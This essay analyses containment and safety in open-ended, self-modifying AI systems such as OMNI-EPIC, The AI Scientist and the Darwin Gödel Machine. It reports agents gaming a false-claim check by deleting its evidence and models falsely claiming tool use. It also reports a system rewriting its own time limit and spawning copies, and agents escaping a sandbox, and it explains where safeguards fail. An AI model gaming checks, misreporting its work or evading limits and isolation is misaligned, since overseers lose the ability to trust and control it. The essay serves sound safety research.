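An agent in a simulator can do little harm until someone takes it out. Open-ended search in the real world was too expensive in 2020, so Ecoffet and colleagues assumed that researchers would train agents in simulation before moving them into real machines. From 2024, some researchers in the same circle built systems that write and run programs, which can affect the computer they run on as soon as they start.

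### A second simulator in place of reality

Ecoffet and colleagues had suggested letting a second, more exact simulator stand in for reality. With POET, the test could go like this:

1. Run POET as usual until it has a collection of walkers that pass 230 points on their own courses.
2. Recreate the courses in a second simulator, either by changing constants such as gravity or friction or by rebuilding the courses in a more realistic physics engine.
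3. Run each walker on its course in the second simulator without further training, and record which ones still pass and what the others do.
4. Train the failures a little more in the second simulator and see how many recover.

Suppose 20 walkers pass in the first simulator and 14 of them pass in the second. The 70% pass rate measures how fragile the walkers are, but it doesn't distinguish a walker that stops in front of a gap from one that loses its balance and thrashes. To learn about safety, a researcher would have to look at how the other six failed.

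Step 4 also makes the second simulator unsuitable for testing how a walker copes with an unfamiliar world, because the walker has now trained there. The designer needs a third simulator or a real robot for that test.

Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a second simulator doesn't fully represent reality. Both simulators can also have the same gap. If neither contains anything breakable, a walker that kicks through glass bottles will pass in both. A physical test avoids this, but it might need hand-built courses and, because many open-ended systems involve several agents at once, several robots. To make such tests more practical, Ecoffet and colleagues also asked for a shared, open-source kit of standard robots and parts that any laboratory could use to repeat the move from simulation to reality.

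A controller trained in simulation can work in the real world. In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained one to solve a Rubik's cube with a simulated robot hand, then ran it on a real hand. They varied the simulator's physics more and more widely during training, so that the real world would be just another variation. This makes a controller more robust, but a designer who trains on every variation has none left for testing.

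Clune was less concerned about the gap in 2019 because he expected a general AI to learn efficiently enough to adapt to a robot body by itself. That would fix clumsiness, but an agent with harmful aims would adapt just as well.

### Worlds written as programs

POET described each course with a short list of numbers. *OMNI-EPIC*, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune published in 2024, uses a program instead. Language models propose a task in English and then write Python code that builds the simulated world, moves the objects in it, awards points and determines when an attempt is over. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix the code before the system drops the task. A simulated robot then trains on the remaining tasks. In one of the five short runs with training, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system discarded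 another task as uninteresting.

Faldor and his colleagues limited the model to writing code for one physics simulator. The paper's main text has no safety section and doesn't mention a sandbox, although its introduction cites the 2019 and 2020 papers on the dangers of open-ended AI.

The simulator is a reasonable container for the robot, which can only move, turn and jump inside it. But the code that builds the simulated world is an ordinary Python program that runs outside it, and asking a model to write for one simulator doesn't restrict what that program can do to the computer. With the models of 2024, the more likely problem was a mistake, such as a program that fills the disk.

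The long-term plan would make containment harder. Faldor and his colleagues want a system that could produce any possible learning environment, and they suggest letting it download, install or modify any simulator, or write a new one. Installing software from the internet requires a network connection and permission to change the machine, both of which a sandbox usually restricts.

The generated code can also fail to enforce safety inside the simulated world. In one task, a robot has to sort rubble on a building site while avoiding a moving bulldozer and an excavator. The robot gets 10 points for each piece it puts in the right bin and loses 1 point for each moment it touches a vehicle. The success check requires only that all the rubble is in the bins and that the robot is back near its starting point, so a robot could drive into the bulldozer and still pass. Nobody trained any robots in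 the run that produced this task, so no robot took advantage of this.

In a study, 50 participants agreed with the automatic success checks 72.7% of the time. Faldor and his colleagues argue that these checks are harder to exploit than the points, because the robot doesn't learn from them. That is true within a single task, but when a robot passes, its task joins the archive, and robots on similar later tasks start from its trained network. They can therefore inherit bad behavior that the check missed.

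### The AI Scientist's time limit

In 2024, Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues released The AI Scientist, a project of the company Sakana AI with university researchers, again including Clune. The system proposes machine-learning research ideas, edits and runs code to test them, and writes a paper on the results.

Lu and colleagues reported that their system, The AI Scientist, did several things they hadn't intended. When experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept starting new copies of itself until a person stepped in. They said their version had very little isolation and recommended that anyone running it use strict sandboxing, with restricted internet access and a cap on storage.

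The time limit failed because it was in code the system was meant to edit. A human programmer whose experiment timed out might also raise the limit, but would usually know whether they were allowed to. The episode is evidence that a rule is a weak safeguard when the program it restricts can rewrite it, but not that the system wanted to escape supervision. The program-repair search that deleted its own answer files had shown a similar weakness years earlier.

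A more robust time limit runs outside the sandbox. The host computer starts a clock and shuts down the whole sandbox when time is up, even if the code inside has changed its own settings. This doesn't require predicting how a program might misbehave.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The next step was a system that edits its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so Zhang and colleagues' system instead tests each change on programming tasks and keeps a growing archive of working versions.

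The original Gödel machine was designed to change its own code only after proving the change useful by its own measure. Such a proof would not have guaranteed safety, but it would have come before the change, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine has to run an altered agent to find out how it behaves.

In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, an earlier system from Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Clune, a separate, fixed "meta-agent" writes new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones. They warned users that the system runs untrusted code written by a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the fixed meta-agent, so an agent that gets better at programming can also get better at improving itself. The language model inside stays the same, and the agents change only the code around it, such as their tools and working methods.

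Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the parent's records, usually from a task it failed, and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to carry out the proposal.
4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system throws it away.
5. Otherwise it joins the archive, and the more promising agents go on to longer tests.

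*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an analysis of the project's released logs, gives the rule for picking parents. An agent's weight in the draw is

weight = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of tasks it solved, c is the number of children it already has, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets about 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be picked as the better agent with nine children.

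This keeps weaker agents available for later ones to build on. In the run on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage at the first drop.

The same rule also keeps flawed agents available. Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, and the only condition for joining is that the agent can still program. If a flawed agent has a 1% chance of selection in each of 60 remaining rounds, there is a 45% chance that it becomes a parent at least once. The condition also favours self-modification, because an agent that became cautious enough to refuse to edit code would fail the entry test and the system would discard it.

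After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A version with a fixed meta-agent improved at first and then levelled off, which suggests that the older, more controllable design performs somewhat worse. This evidence is weak because the released logs contain one run of each version on each benchmark, and repeated runs of a search can produce quite different results.

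Zhang and colleagues also tested agents outside the conditions in which they were developed, much as the two-simulator test would have done for POET's walkers. The best agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The best agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the starting agent's 20.0%. The agents' improvements were evidently not specific to one benchmark. But the tests measured programming skill, so they don't show whether an agent that behaves well on one set of tasks would behave well on another.

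### What its safeguards covered

Zhang and colleagues described their precautions in some detail. Each of them leaves something uncovered.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated sandbox | Changes to the host computer | Anything that happens inside the sandbox, including cheating on a test |
| Time and resource limits | Runaway programs | Harm that is quick and cheap |
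| Limited network access | What an agent can reach online | Whatever connections stay open |
| Narrow scope | Agents may change their own code, but not the language model or the rules of the archive | Later systems with a wider scope |
| Monitoring of scores and code changes | Changes that nobody notices | Changes whose effects reviewers don't understand |
| Archive of every change | Loss of the history needed to trace a problem or go back to an earlier version | Harm that happens before anyone looks |
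| No use in real software projects | Harm to outside users | What other people do with the released code |

The network limit could not easily have blocked all internet access, because the agents relied on language models hosted on other companies' servers. To close that connection, a researcher would have to run the language model locally, which rules out most of the strongest models.

Human review was more realistic here than in most open-ended searches because the system was slow. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced 80 agents, or about six a day, and a person can read that many sets of code changes. A person could not keep up if the search ran a hundred times faster, and Zhang and colleagues want it to use computing power more efficiently.

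The limit on scope is less clear. Zhang and colleagues write in their safety discussion that the agents could modify their own Python code, but in their ethics statement they describe the scope as that code "and evaluation harnesses", the software that runs and scores the tests. If an agent could rewrite the software that scores it, a high score would be weak evidence of its ability. The wording may only mean that the agents worked within both, but this is the one boundary in such a system that needs an exact description.

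Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. They concluded that sandboxing and the limits of the language models of the time kept the work within safe bounds. Those limits give less protection with each new generation of models.

### A safety check that the system gamed

The language models in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that tests code, when they hadn't. Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment to see whether the system could reduce these false claims if it was scored on doing so. Some of the resulting changes were real attempts at a solution, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the information that the check used to detect false claims, despite instructions to leave that part alone.

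The researchers published the episode as an example of a system exploiting its objective, and they could see from the record of code changes what the agent had done. No harm followed, since everything took place in a sandbox, but the sandbox didn't prevent the cheating because the agent didn't need to leave it. The agent had corrupted a safety score, so if researchers had used that score alone to decide which agent was ready for release, they would have picked that one.

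Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system might include a part that can evaluate and halt the rest and that the agents can't modify. This would have stopped The AI Scientist from changing its time limit. It would only partly have prevented the false claims, because the agent cheated by changing the evidence it gave the check. The protected part would also have to collect its own evidence, for example by recording on the host computer which tools an agent had used.

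### Can outsiders use the record?

Sheth and colleagues warn that it is hard to trace how open-ended systems produce their results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive partly addresses this problem. More than a year after the system's paper appeared, people outside the project could still reconstruct the agents' family tree from the released logs. For six complete runs, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* recovers every agent's parent, the text of the proposal that led to it and its result on each task.

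The logs also show that the language model that proposes improvements sees the results of hidden tests, which the agent doesn't see while it solves the task. The model is instructed not to propose changes that fit only that task. This protection depends on the model following the instruction, and an agent ignored an instruction in the experiment on false claims. The good scores on the other benchmark suggest that the protection mostly worked.

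Even a complete record is limited evidence of what caused a change in score. Language models are partly random, so the same agent can score differently on a second attempt, and a higher score after a change doesn't prove that the change helped. Some of the Polyglot evaluations were also incomplete. The 2026 analysis excludes them from its main results and counts them as failures in a separate check. The record can still show what an agent's code looked like and where it came from, which is enough to remove a bad agent and all its descendants.

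### Successors that change more of themselves

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later extension of the idea, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which considers how well an agent's descendants are likely to do as well as the agent's own score. An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants, and an agent with a high score may have poor ones. Tracking descendants might also help with safety, since a system could stop creating new agents from one that passes every check but whose descendants keep failing them.

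The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent before relying on it, which leaves a natural pause for a check. An agent that changes itself during a task has no such pause, so a check would have to run continuously or approve each change as it happens.

Hyperagents, a 2026 system with Zhang as first author, goes furthest. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its agents, but people wrote its rules for choosing parents and its instructions for proposing changes. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that a future version might modify the rules for choosing parents. Once a system can rewrite such rules, any that people want to keep must be placed where the system can't change them.

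### Was sandboxing ever proposed?

None of the three main safety papers proposes a sandbox. In his 2019 section on safety, Clune calls for precautions but doesn't name any. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues discuss human intervention and ways to avoid evaluating dangerous candidates, but they don't mention sandboxing. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues recommend safe exploration, limits on side effects and human oversight. Unlike a sandbox, which limits what an agent's choices can affect, these methods influence what the agent chooses to do.

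The most likely reason for the omission is that the early systems didn't seem to need containment. A POET walker is a small network whose only outputs are motor commands to a simulated body, so it was already isolated, though no one had planned this as a safety measure. By 2024 that was changing, and Hughes and colleagues noted that the danger grows when an open-ended system acts directly on its surroundings. The same paper describes the internet as a rich environment for such systems to learn in. An agent can't learn on the live internet while cut off from it, though it could learn from saved copies of web pages.

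Of the four papers on systems that write and run code, Darwin Gödel Machine reports using sandboxes, and The AI Scientist recommends them after the fact. Sandboxing is a standard precaution in this line of work, but not a universal one, and four systems are too few to rank it against other safeguards. The papers also come from one circle of researchers, since Clune co-wrote all four.

Sheth and colleagues include sandboxes among their 2026 proposals, in a single sentence about limiting what systems can do in the real world while better oversight develops. They also expect open-ended systems to move out of sandboxes as they gain memory, tools and independence. Sandboxes are most useful during research, because a system that manages someone's email or repairs a company's software needs access to that email or software.

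Isolation can also fail during research. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were working on a set task, not conducting an open-ended search.

An open-ended search would test a sandbox differently, through the number of agents it tries. If each agent had a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on a way out, a search that tried a million agents would have a 63% chance of producing at least one that escaped. If escaping also raised an agent's score, the archive would keep that agent, and later agents could build on its method.
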